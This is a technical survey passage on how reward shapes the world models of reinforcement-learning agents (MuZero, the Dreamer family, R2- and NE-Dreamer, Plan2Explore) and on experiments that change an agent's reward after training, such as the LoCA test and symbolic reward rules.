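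Changing the reward predictions is also harder than in MC-AIXI-CTW. The hidden state has no fixed meaning, so an engineer cannot write the new reward as a formula over it and has to train a new output on examples. That output can be accurate only if the hidden state retains the information the new reward depends on.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze can also update the policy and value estimates. It reruns the search on old games with the latest weights and uses the results as fresh training targets. If an engineer replaced the rewards in the stored games, the same procedure could retrain the whole agent without new play. Schrittwieser and colleagues instead used it to learn more from less experience. With 200 million frames of each Atari game, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median score of 731%, where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

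### Dreamer's world model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, describe DreamerV2, and Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe DreamerV3. Both agents use a *recurrent state-space model*, a network that carries a memory from step to step. At each step it does the following:

1. The sequence model computes a memory state $h_t$ from the previous memory, the previous code and the previous action.
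2. The encoder combines $h_t$ with the new image $x_t$ to produce a code $z_t$. In DreamerV2 the code consists of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values.
3. The dynamics predictor guesses the code from $h_t$ alone, without the image.
4. Three heads read $h_t$ and $z_t$ together. The decoder reconstructs the image, the reward head predicts the reward $r_t$, and the continuation head predicts whether the episode goes on, written $c_t$.

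The third step lets the model run without images. Once the dynamics predictor is accurate, the model can use its own predictions as input and simulate many steps ahead.

DreamerV3's loss for one step is

$$-\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The first three terms penalise the decoder, the reward head and the continuation head for giving a low probability to what actually happened. The other two compare the encoder's distribution over codes, $q_t$, with the dynamics predictor's distribution, $p_t$:

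$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\max\bigl(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q_t)\,\|\,p_t]\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\max\bigl(1,\mathrm{KL}[q_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_t)]\bigr)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is 0 when they agree. The symbol sg stands for *stop-gradient*, which leaves a quantity's value unchanged but blocks the gradient through it during training. The first loss therefore moves only the prediction towards the code, while the second, with a tenth of the weight, moves only the code towards the prediction, making codes easier to predict. Neither loss has any effect when the divergence is below 1. Without that limit, training could make the codes predictable by removing information from them.

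Reward affects the world model through the reward head, whose gradient passes back into the memory and the encoder. DreamerV2 scores reward and image predictions with half the squared error, but it sums the image errors over 4,096 grey pixels, while the reward has only one error. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a reward prediction that is off by 1 adds as much to the loss as an image in which every pixel is off by 1/64.

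Both ways of training can produce strong players. After training on 200 million frames of each Atari game, DreamerV3 had a median score of 830% of a human player's, compared with 693% for MuZero in the same table. In Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV3 scored 1,852.

### An actor that learns in imagination

Dreamer chooses actions without search. Besides the world model, it has an *actor*, which is its policy, and a *critic*, which is its value function, and it trains both on trajectories that the world model generates. Each trajectory starts from a state that the model computed for a moment in stored play. For 15 steps, the actor picks an action and the model produces the next state without generating an image. The reward head then assigns each generated state a reward, and the continuation head estimates the chance that the episode would have continued.

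From these outputs, Dreamer computes an estimated return for each imagined step:

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}\bigr]$$

where $v$ is the critic's estimate and $\lambda$ is 0.95. The formula relies mostly on imagined rewards and uses the critic for whatever lies beyond the fifteenth step. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor learns to make an action more likely if the return exceeded the critic's estimate and less likely if it fell short. DreamerV2 trained its actor on 468 billion imagined states in each run, almost 10,000 times the number of real images it received.

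DreamerV2 keeps the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their errors do not change it. DreamerV3, however, also trains the critic on stored play, and value gradients help shape the model's states. The old goal therefore affects its world model through predicted returns as well as predicted rewards.

When either agent acts in the real environment, it updates its state and samples an action from the actor, without using the reward head. Suppose a Dreamer agent in the lever room pulls the lever with probability 0.99, and an engineer corrects the reward head so that it predicts reward only for the light. The actor's probabilities stay the same, so the agent keeps pulling the lever however long it runs. MC-AIXI-CTW plans before every action, so it could change its choice on its next move.

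The engineer has to retrain the actor, but can do so on imagined trajectories. DreamerV2 runs 2,500 of these at once. If they all started in the room, about 25 would begin with a press of the switch, and the new reward head would give those presses a high reward. Retraining this way takes computing time but no new experience, provided that the model predicts the light correctly.

The stored play still contains the old rewards, so if the engineer keeps training the world model on it, the reward loss will teach the reward head to predict reward for the lever again. DreamerV3's critic would also learn from the old rewards directly. The engineer has to relabel the stored rewards or leave them out of training. With Dreamer, the engineer can write a reward as a function of the image, such as whether the lamp is lit, and apply it both to stored images and to images decoded from imagined states.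 MuZero has no decoder for its hidden states.

### Blocking one gradient at a time

Hafner and colleagues used stop-gradients to test how much DreamerV2's world model depends on reward. In one version, they blocked the gradient from the reward head before it reached the model's states. The head still learned to predict rewards, but only from states that other errors had shaped. In another, they blocked the image gradient the same way. They trained each version on 55 Atari games and counted a difference of less than 5% as a tie.

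| Gradient blocked | Games better | Games worse | Tied | Median score (human = 1) | Mean score (human = 1) | Mean score (world record = 1, capped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The agent barely learned to play without image gradients, but without reward gradients it did about as well as before on two of the three summary scores. A split of 22 to 15 is also weak evidence of harm, since 37 coin tosses would come out at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The fall in the mean score from 11.33 to 6.18 looks more serious, but Hafner and colleagues warn that a few games with very low human scores dominate this average.

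The result is good evidence that DreamerV2 can learn a useful world model with little help from the reward gradient. It is weaker evidence that the model learned about the task only from images, because learning to predict when an episode ends still shaped its states. In many Atari games the episode ends when the player runs out of lives, which greatly affects the score.

MuZero works without image gradients, so DreamerV2's failure without them does not show that a world model needs them. With those gradients blocked, DreamerV2's states could learn only from rewards, episode endings and the match between codes and their predictions. MuZero's hidden states also learn from values and the search's choices, which provide a varied training signal even at steps without a reward.

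Hafner and colleagues suggest that the 15 improvements may have come from representations that were less specific to past rewards and so generalised better to new situations. That is plausible, but every agent in the experiment was tested on the same reward it had trained on.

Hafner and colleagues ran the DreamerV3 version of the experiment on 14 tasks from several benchmarks. They blocked the reward and value gradients together in one set of runs and the reconstruction gradient in the other. Reconstruction again mattered most, while the reward and value gradients improved results further on some tasks. They plot the results as learning curves, without a count of wins and losses like the one for Atari. Because they blocked reward and value together, the curves don't show which of the two caused the improvement.

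### World models without a decoder

One weakness of reconstruction is that it gives background pixels the same weight as any others. Hafner and colleagues guess that DreamerV2 did poorly in Video Pinball because the ball takes up a single pixel. A decoder that leaves out the ball is wrong about only one pixel in 4,096. Several later designs therefore omit reconstruction, and the reward's influence on the model depends on what replaces it.

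In *MuDreamer* (2024), Burchi and Timofte moved Dreamer closer to MuZero. Their agent still has a decoder, but the decoder's gradients do not reach the rest of the model. The model learns instead by predicting rewards, values, whether the episode continues, and which action the agent has just taken. Predicting the action trains the model to represent whatever the agent can influence, whether or not it affects reward. A cloud that drifts past regardless of what the agent does not help with any of these predictions unless it is related to reward or the end of the episode.

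R2-Dreamer replaces reconstruction with a target that does not depend on the task. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, take the encoder's *embedding* of the image, a list of numbers that summarises it, and train the model's state to match it. Over a batch of examples, they compute the correlation $C_{ij}$ between number $i$ of the state's version and number $j$ of the embedding. The loss is

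$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small when each number matches its counterpart. The second is small when different numbers carry different information, which prevents the model from making the first sum small just by making all the numbers the same. R2-Dreamer trained 1.59 times as fast as DreamerV3 and performed about as well on standard robot-control benchmarks. It did substantially better on a new benchmark in which Morihira and colleagues shrank the objects that matter for the task.

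NE-Dreamer uses a similar loss but compares a forecast with the embedding of the next image instead of the current one. A small transformer, a network that can draw on all the earlier steps, computes the forecast (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026, *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*).

This change matters in the two-feature world, where A keeps its value with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.95. Suppose the embedding has room for only one feature. If it contains A, the best forecast has a correlation of 0.2 with the next value, and the loss is 0.64. If it contains B, the correlation is 0.9 and the loss is 0.01. Training on NE-Dreamer's loss therefore favours B, even if the agent earns reward for guessing A. R2-Dreamer's loss is the same for either feature, because its model receives the current image and can match either one exactly.

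Bredis and colleagues tested NE-Dreamer on four tasks in which the agent has to remember what it saw in a set of 3D rooms. With networks of equal size, it clearly outperformed both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer. Most of the advantage disappeared when they removed the transformer or used the current embedding as the target. After training, they also froze the models and trained a new decoder to reconstruct images from their states. In the examples they show, objects relevant to the task stayed in NE-Dreamer's reconstructions from step to step but faded from the other two models' reconstructions.

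Both designs keep Dreamer's reward loss, which can change what they are trained to predict. A decoder's target is the image, which stays the same whatever the network learns, but here the target is an embedding from an encoder that the reward loss helps train. If the encoder drops a feature because reward never depended on it, the feature also disappears from the target, and the model is not penalized for failing to predict it. The second sum in the loss pushes the embedding to hold varied information but does not specify which information. The good scores of NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer therefore show that a world model can work without reconstructing pixels, but they do not show how much it would learn without reward.

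### Dreamer 4: video first, reward second

Hafner and colleagues concluded from the DreamerV3 ablation that later versions might learn much of their world model from data without rewards. Dreamer 4 does this. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, train it to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build tools, in three phases:

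1. One network learns to compress video frames, and a large transformer learns to predict the next compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. According to Murphy, the training data are 2,500 hours of recorded human play, with the players' key presses and mouse movements but without rewards.
2. The researchers add extra inputs, called agent tokens, that tell the transformer which task to perform. A policy head learns to imitate the recorded actions for that task, and a reward head learns to predict its rewards. The transformer continues to train on video prediction.
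3. The researchers freeze the transformer. The policy head and a new value head then learn from imagined play, with the reward head supplying the rewards.

Because of this order, the first phase would produce the same model whatever reward came later. A designer with a new goal could return to that model and repeat only the second and third phases. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 produce no such reward-independent model, because errors in predicting reward shape the model from the first reward the agent finds.

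In the second phase, reward does influence the transformer, because errors from the reward and policy heads change its weights. Hafner and colleagues limit the effect in two ways. They keep the video loss, which penalises the transformer if its predictions get worse. They also make attention one-way, so that the agent tokens can attend to the transformer's other inputs but nothing else can attend to them. Otherwise the model might learn, for example, that diamonds tend to appear whenever the task is to find diamonds, because the recordings with that label often contain them, and an agent training in that model could expect diamonds without digging for them.

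One-way attention prevents the task from directly influencing a forecast, but training the reward head can still change the weights it shares with forecasting. In DreamerV2, the large number of pixels makes reward a small part of the training signal, but Dreamer 4 rescales all its losses to a similar size. The world model could therefore depend on the reward to some degree by the end of the second phase.

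The third phase cannot add to this dependence while the transformer stays frozen. Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole transformer in this phase brings a small further benefit, but that the prediction losses must then stay on to preserve what the model has already learned to do. This suggests that training for reward alone would gradually damage the predictions.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, without interacting with the game during training. It learns from fixed recordings, so the human players' goals affect the model's training data, but the agent's own pursuit of reward does not. If few players built bridges, the model would have little data about bridges. The third phase also penalises the policy for departing from its imitation of the players, which would make it harder for the policy to achieve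 any goal that requires very different behaviour.

### Reward also chooses the data

The stop-gradient experiments changed how errors trained the world model, but in every run an agent trying to earn reward still collected the data. Reward can therefore still strongly affect what the model learns. For example, DreamerV3's Minecraft agent learned by playing, and it earned a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, including a furnace and an iron pickaxe. An agent rewarded for building furnaces will store many images of them, so its world model can learn what furnaces look like and what they do even if a stop-gradient blocks every reward error. An agent playing at random would rarely get as far as a furnace, so its model would have little data about them.

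Differences in the training data also complicate the comparison between image and reward gradients. When Hafner and colleagues blocked DreamerV2's image gradients, the actor received poor representations and played badly. In many games, a bad player sees only the opening, so the world model also had less varied data to learn from. Both effects contributed to the collapse in scores. When they blocked reward gradients, the actor still played well and kept reaching the parts of each game where a good player earns points.

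An experimenter could measure the effect of the loss alone by training both versions on the same recordings. To measure the effect of the data, they could keep the loss the same and train one model on recordings of a reward-seeking agent and another on recordings from the kind of reward-free exploration that Jin and colleagues analysed.

The table sets each agent against the tests of separate parts and separate training, with the loss and the data in different columns.

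| Agent | Separate parts | Separate training: loss | Separate training: data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Partly: one network outputs both the next state and the reward | No: only reward, value and policy errors train the model | No: the agent collects its own |
| DreamerV2 | Yes | Nearly: reward errors reach the model, but blocking them changes most scores little | No: the agent collects its own |
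| DreamerV3 | Yes | Partly: reconstruction matters most, but reward and value errors help on some tasks | No: the agent collects its own |
| MuDreamer | Yes | No: reward and value errors are among the main signals | No: the agent collects its own |
| R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer | Yes | Partly: reward errors also shape the embeddings that the model has to match or predict | No: the agent collects its own |
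| Dreamer 4 | Yes, although the heads share a transformer | Yes in the first phase, no in the second; the model is frozen in the third | Yes: human recordings |

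## Experiments that change the reward after training

The most direct way to find out whether an agent's reward is replaceable is to train the agent, change the reward and see how it behaves. In some experiments, the agent has to discover the change from the rewards it receives, as ordinary AIXI would. In others, the experimenters supply the new reward, either as a formula or as new labels on stored experience. Only the second kind matches the test of a replaceable reward exactly, because an agent needs new experience to discover a change. But an agent that discovers a change in one place and then acts on it everywhere has passed much of the test.

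An agent may do badly after the reward changes because its world model is wrong or incomplete, its training data is out of date, or its policy is still optimized for the old reward. Each problem needs a different remedy, and only a faulty model would show that prediction itself depends on the old reward.

### A change the agent sees in one place

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. They took the idea from experiments that neuroscientists use to tell habit from planning in people and rodents. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first T1 pays 4, T2 pays 2 and nothing else pays anything. The experimenters then lower the reward at T1 to 1.

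The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains with the original rewards until it stops improving.
2. The experimenters lower the reward at T1 and start every episode close to it, beyond a one-way passage. Whatever the agent does, it sees only the area around T1.
3. The agent trains with the new rewards in the whole environment. The experimenters regularly pause the training, start the agent about halfway between the end points, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

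The second phase resembles the long stay in the lever room. An ideal planner learns there that T1 now pays 1, and heads for T2 from the first evaluation of the third phase. The *LoCA regret* measures how far an agent falls short of this:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of episodes in evaluation $i$ that reach T2, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that fails every episode for 5,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 5,000.

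van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test on a grid of 25 by 4 cells with a discount of 0.97. At that discount, an agent prefers a reward of 4 to a reward of 2 unless the 4 is at least 23 steps farther away, so the change at T1 reverses the best direction in most of the grid. Q-learning had a regret of 39,520. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that passes each reward back over many recent steps at once, had a regret of 14,920. An agent that kept a table of transitions and rewards and planned thoroughly with it had a regret of 0. Its regret stayed at 0 when the experimenters made it learn ten times more slowly, and when they added an irrelevant variable that made its table of situations five times as large.

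Having a model did not guarantee this result. The next table compares models that predict different numbers of steps ahead.

| Steps ahead | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

A five-step model predicts where the agent will be five steps after an action, which depends on the four actions it takes in between. If the agent always went on to T1 during training, the model learns that habit as if it were part of the environment. Longer predictions helped the agent learn one task but made it much worse at adapting to another, because the model had learned behaviour that served the old goal.

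### MuZero on Mountain Car

van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered cart has to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was a new end point that the cart reached by coming almost to rest at the bottom. With its best settings, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ) and 0 for an ideal planner. Its regret with the other settings ranged from 2,460 to 6,120.

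One of those settings is the share of random noise that MuZero mixes into its policy network's probabilities for the first move of each search. Raising that share from 10% to 20% cut the LoCA regret by 62%, but cut the regret for learning the task from scratch by only 27%. We would expect this if the old policy was keeping the search away from better actions, as in the light switch example. But the LoCA regret rose again at 40% noise, and at 60% or more MuZero no longer learned the right policy. Doubling the number of simulations from 50 to 100 made little difference.

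MuZero's lead over Sarsa(λ) is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the agent sees rewards everywhere in the third phase, so almost any reinforcement learning method will eventually relearn the task. Better exploration or a better description of the situation can speed this up without any planning. Wan and colleagues therefore measure performance during the second phase, while the agent is still training only near T1, and call an agent adaptive if it earns close to the best possible return from starting points across the whole environment.

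Wan and colleagues also show that an agent can fail this test even when its type of model is adequate. They compared two agents that learned the same kind of one-step table and updated one value at each step. The agent that picked situations to update at random from the whole grid adapted. The agent that updated only the situation it was in failed, because in the second phase it was always near T1 and its values elsewhere still reflected the old reward of 4. It mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, so it did worse than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1.

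They believe MuZero fails partly for the same reason, because it computes new value targets only for situations along the paths it has taken. If they are right, a better model alone would not make MuZero adapt.

### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Wan and colleagues ran the improved test on DreamerV2 and PlaNet. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, has a similar world model but searches for a sequence of actions at each step instead of training an actor. The agents saw small colour images of a two-jointed arm and had to steer its tip to one of two targets. Both learned the original task well, but neither adapted when the reward at T1 fell.

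The cause was visible in the rewards that DreamerV2's model predicted. When the experimenters kept the agent's replay buffer, it still held many old rewards from T1, and the model continued to overestimate the reward there. When they emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour, the model learned the new reward at T1 but lost its predictions for everywhere else. Neural networks often lose knowledge that their training data no longer cover, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

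Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved both problems by changing which memories the agent discards. Instead of dropping the oldest item overall, as a full buffer normally does, theirs drops the oldest item from the neighbourhood of the newest one, once that neighbourhood holds enough items. New rewards at T1 therefore replace the old ones there, and memories of T2 remain. They identify neighbours with a small network, trained beforehand on random behaviour to give similar codes to situations one action apart. For DreamerV2 and PlaNet, they erase only the outdated rewards and keep the old sequences of images and actions, so the model can still learn from them how the arm moves.

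With this buffer, both agents came close to the best possible return while training only near T1. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5, which is more than the actual reward of 2 at T2, so an actor that kept going to T1 was choosing correctly based on that wrong prediction.

DreamerV2 thus failed to adapt mainly because its stored rewards were outdated. The same networks adapted once those rewards were gone, and an engineer who knew about the change could have corrected them directly. However, the test made adapting easier because both targets gave rewards from the start, so the original task already encouraged the model to represent both. The new task only reversed which target was worth more, without rewarding anything that had previously been irrelevant.

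The tasks were also easy to explore, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may require changes to DreamerV2's planning as well. They did not test MuZero, so its value updates might still prevent it from adapting.

An agent with an ordinary buffer can appear to adapt for a while. In a small grid world with 256 situations, a simpler neural-network agent with a very large buffer briefly reached near-optimal performance after the change. At that point the buffer held more new rewards from T1 than old ones, and it still held memories of the rest of the grid. Performance declined as the buffer lost those memories.

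### MuZero's model away from its own policy

A new reward usually calls for a new policy, so the model has to make good predictions about behaviour that the agent has seldom or never tried. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this without changing the reward. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then ran the same actions in the real environment and in each agent's model. For a policy $\pi$ and a horizon of $h$ steps, they defined the model's error as

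$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,(r_{t+k}-u_k)\Bigr]\Bigr|$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the real reward and $u_k$ is the reward that the model predicts $k$ steps ahead. Because the average comes before the absolute value, an overestimate on one path can cancel an underestimate on another.

MuZero's model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and its error grew as the policy moved further from the one that had collected the training data. The model comes closest to value equivalence for policies like those MuZero has already followed, which limits how much planning can improve the policy.

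MuZero plays well despite this because its policy network steers the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is most accurate. He and colleagues consider this a benefit, since the agent in effect avoids plans it cannot evaluate. After the reward changes, the same steering becomes a problem, but removing it would lead the search to actions for which the model is least reliable. Good scores on the original task would not reveal either problem.

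He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may mainly be a richer way to represent its policy and value function. If so, MuZero is closer to a model-free agent than its design suggests. They also found that searching with the model gave much better results than following the policy network alone, though they note that the value network may account for part of the gain. All three environments were deterministic and fully visible. The reward never changed, so the study gives only indirect evidence about new rewards. Still, a model that mispredicts its training reward along unfamiliar paths is unlikely to do better with an unfamiliar reward.

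### New levels and new tasks

A natural remedy is to give MuZero's model something to learn besides reward, value and policy. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tried three additional losses, none of which uses the reward:

- With *reconstruction*, the model has to reproduce images.
- With a *contrastive* loss, it has to tell an image that really followed from the current one apart from unrelated images.
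- With a *self-predictive* loss, it has to predict the network's own later internal states.

The experiments tested the agents on two kinds of novelty. Procgen is a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. The layout and appearance change, but the reward follows the same logic, so the agent is still rewarded for collecting a coin, for example. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In its hardest benchmark, an agent trains on 45 tasks and then faces tasks with new reward functions, such as pushing an object instead of picking it up.

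On unseen Procgen levels, MuZero outperformed earlier methods after training on 30 million frames per game, compared with their 200 million. It also beat a Q-learning agent built from the same code and network. The additional losses improved its scores further and reduced the variety of training levels it needed. In Meta-World, MuZero did well on its training tasks and on familiar tasks with new goal positions. But the additional losses helped less on unseen tasks, and Anand and colleagues conclude that transfer to new tasks may require a different approach.

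People often describe both abilities as generalisation, but an agent can cope with thousands of new mazes and still have a reward that is hard to replace. The experiment does not show which component was responsible in Meta-World. The additional losses changed what the model learned from each image, but an agent pursuing the 45 training rewards still chose which images the model saw.

### Exploring before there is a task

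Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the task from data collection as well. The agent explores before it has a task, then uses its world model to learn one. During exploration, it trains a group of small networks to predict what will happen next and earns an internal reward for going where their predictions disagree. Disagreement is a better guide than surprise because a coin toss remains surprising however often the agent sees it, while the networks' predictions soon converge on equal odds for heads and tails, so the agent moves on. The method resembles the reward-free exploration that Jin and colleagues analysed, but uses neural networks.

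In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 24 internal rewards and the world models of DreamerV3, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer. Their design comes close to testing separate training and then replaceable reward. They block the gradients from the task's rewards and values, so the task cannot shape the model through the loss. The agent explores only for its internal reward, so the task cannot shape the data either. Meanwhile, a separate reward head and actor learn the task from whatever task rewards the agent encounters.

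Keller and colleagues call the resulting performance "zero-shot" because the agent has gathered no experience while pursuing the task. The reward head still needs examples of the reward, and it would have nothing to learn from if the explorer never encountered that reward.

They first used 25 control tasks in which the agent receives measurements of a simulated body, such as the positions of its joints. After a million steps of exploration, many of the methods matched an agent that had trained on the task itself. So on these tasks, an agent can perform very well using a model that learned without the task's reward.

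The results were much weaker in Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and crafts tools. After exploring from images for five million steps, the best method reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task, and many methods did no better than random exploration. The images do not seem to be the main obstacle, since several methods did nearly as well as task-specific training in another experiment, even from images. In that experiment, the agents explored with a simulated two-legged walker in an environment set up for standing, then learned to stand, walk and run from the same model.

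A more likely obstacle is that Craftax achievements build on one another, as in Minecraft, so an explorer that misses an early step collects no data on later ones. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may predict familiar situations accurately but poorly represent the steps needed for further progress. They also suspect its memory is too weak for long chains of dependent steps.

They found a sign of this when they varied how long the new actor trained in imagination before it began to practise. In the walker tasks, more imagined training improved both its initial performance and its later learning. In Craftax, raising the number of updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved its initial score but slowed its later improvement. At 500,000 updates the initial score rose no further, and later learning was much worse because the actor had become committed to behaviour that an incomplete model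 allowed.

### Practice after exploration

Keller and colleagues also measured how quickly an agent learns a task once it can practise. They kept the world model and the stored experience but discarded the actor, the critic and the reward head, so that no old policy could affect learning. They briefly trained new heads with the world model frozen. The agent then practised the task for 500,000 steps in Craftax, with the world model unfrozen and the gradients from the task's reward turned back on.

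The best agent scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of practice steps, and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. The best agent had explored with a method called Never Give Up, which favours situations that are new both within the current episode and across all the agent's episodes.

This sixfold saving leaves out the five million steps of exploration. For a single task, exploring first took 5.5 million steps in total, more than starting from scratch. If every task brought the same saving, exploring first would take fewer steps overall from the second task on, at 6 million against 6.2 million. The result shows that experience gathered without the task is a good starting point for learning it, but not that the original model was sufficient, because the model kept learning during practice and the agent kept its old data.

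Even after broad exploration, agents still fail at some tasks. In a simulated kitchen, one of the 24 methods succeeded with the microwave every time, but none opened the hinged cabinet, and only one succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

### A reward written in symbols

Keller's agents had to learn each new reward from examples. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, let a designer write it down instead. They modified DreamerV3 so that its reward predictions pass through a small set of *symbols*, which are properties with a fixed meaning, such as the agent's coordinates. If $h_t$ is the model's memory and $z_t$ its code for the current situation, the predicted probability of a reward $r_t$ is

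$$p(r_t\mid z_t,h_t)=\sum_{s} p(r_t\mid s)\;p(s\mid z_t,h_t)$$

The designer supplies the first factor, the reward rule, and the network learns the second, the probability of each combination of symbols $s$. Suppose the goal is the cell in column 2 and row 7, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to that column and 0.8 to that row. If the model treats column and row as independent, the predicted chance of a reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To move the goal, the designer changes the column and row numbers in the rule without changing the network.

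The symbols can describe only part of the world. In a grid with four rooms, the reward depends only on the agent's position, but the agent also has to know which way it is facing. The model keeps that direction in its memory and code and can use it to predict movement.

Tamassia and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in one room and then moved the goal to the opposite room. They used small and large grids, small and large 3D versions with a first-person view, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. After the change, the agent planned with a tree search that used no policy network or value estimates, so behavior learned for the old goal could not affect its choices.

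| Model used for planning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Learned, with the correct symbols given for every training state | 75.6% |
| Learned, with the correct symbols given only at possible goals | 69.6% |
| Perfect simulator | 79.3% |

The same search failed about a fifth of the time even with a perfect simulator, so most of the failures came from the limited search rather than the learned model. Neither learned model ever succeeded in the hardest version of the large 3D rooms, where the goal was farthest away.

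This is the clearest success at replacing the reward. The designer told the agent about the new reward, and the agent often acted well immediately, without new experience. But the environments were small. The agents also started from random positions, and in three of the five environments they began with a phase of exploration, so their data covered places that the old reward did not require them to visit.

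The researchers also froze the model and trained a new actor in imagination. With full symbol labels, the agents adapted almost immediately in all five environments. An ordinary DreamerV3 mostly failed, even though the researchers relabelled its stored experience with the new reward and trained new reward and continuation heads. It adapted only in the small grid, and only when they let the whole world model change too.

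The old reward's coverage may explain why DreamerV2 succeeded on the LoCA test while DreamerV3 failed in the four rooms. Both LoCA targets had given reward from the beginning, whereas the new goal in the four rooms had never given any, so the old reward had not trained the model to represent that location distinctly. DreamerV3 also failed in the large grid and in Sokoban, but it was unstable on the original task in both and never mastered either, so those failures are weak evidence about the effect of replacing a reward.

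A third version of the agent passed its reward predictions through symbols but received no labels for them. It also failed to learn the original task in the large grid and in Sokoban. After relabelling, however, it adapted in four of the five environments, so it must have adapted in at least one of the two where it had failed. A world model can evidently be good enough for a new task even when the policy trained alongside it never learned the original task.

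The method requires the designer to know in advance which properties future rewards will use. If the designer of the four-room agent later wanted to reward it for facing north, the coordinates could not express that rule, even though the model already tracks direction to predict where the agent will move. Without labels, the network may also learn symbols whose meaning works only for the training goal, and a rule written in coordinates would then reward the wrong places.

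## Model-free agents: what one trained network contains

An engineer who wants to give Dreamer a new goal can keep its world model and retrain the rest. A model-free agent has no world model and isn't trained to predict what happens next. But its network computes an output through many intermediate steps, some of which might represent the world separately from the reward.

### What the outputs combine

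A Q-network takes a situation and returns the expected return of each action. If the agent acts as well as possible from then on, the correct values satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. The right-hand side contains both the reward and the world's dynamics. The network outputs only the total.

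Nobody can separate reward from prediction using the values alone. For any set of values, any discount below 1 and any transition probabilities, even false ones, subtracting the last term of the equation from each value gives a reward that makes all the values correct. The values are therefore consistent with any account of how the world works. Someone who knows the true reward can subtract it instead, which reveals the average value of what follows each action. In a world with 1,000 situations, this gives only one equation for the 999 unknown probabilities for each action in each situation.

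A policy network's output contains even less. The network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and training raises the score of an action that brought a higher return than expected. In the lever world, the network learns to go left whether the lever gives a reward of 1 or 0.6, since both are more than the 0.5 for going right. Dreamer's actor is a policy network, although it trains inside a world model. AIQI predicts returns, as a Q-network does.

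### Extracting a model by asking about goals

Some agents reveal a world model through their choices alone. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for goal-conditioned agents, whose policy takes a goal as input along with the history. The proof requires a world with finitely many situations, all fully visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and with fixed probabilities. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one situation and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

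The theorem assumes that the agent is competent. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

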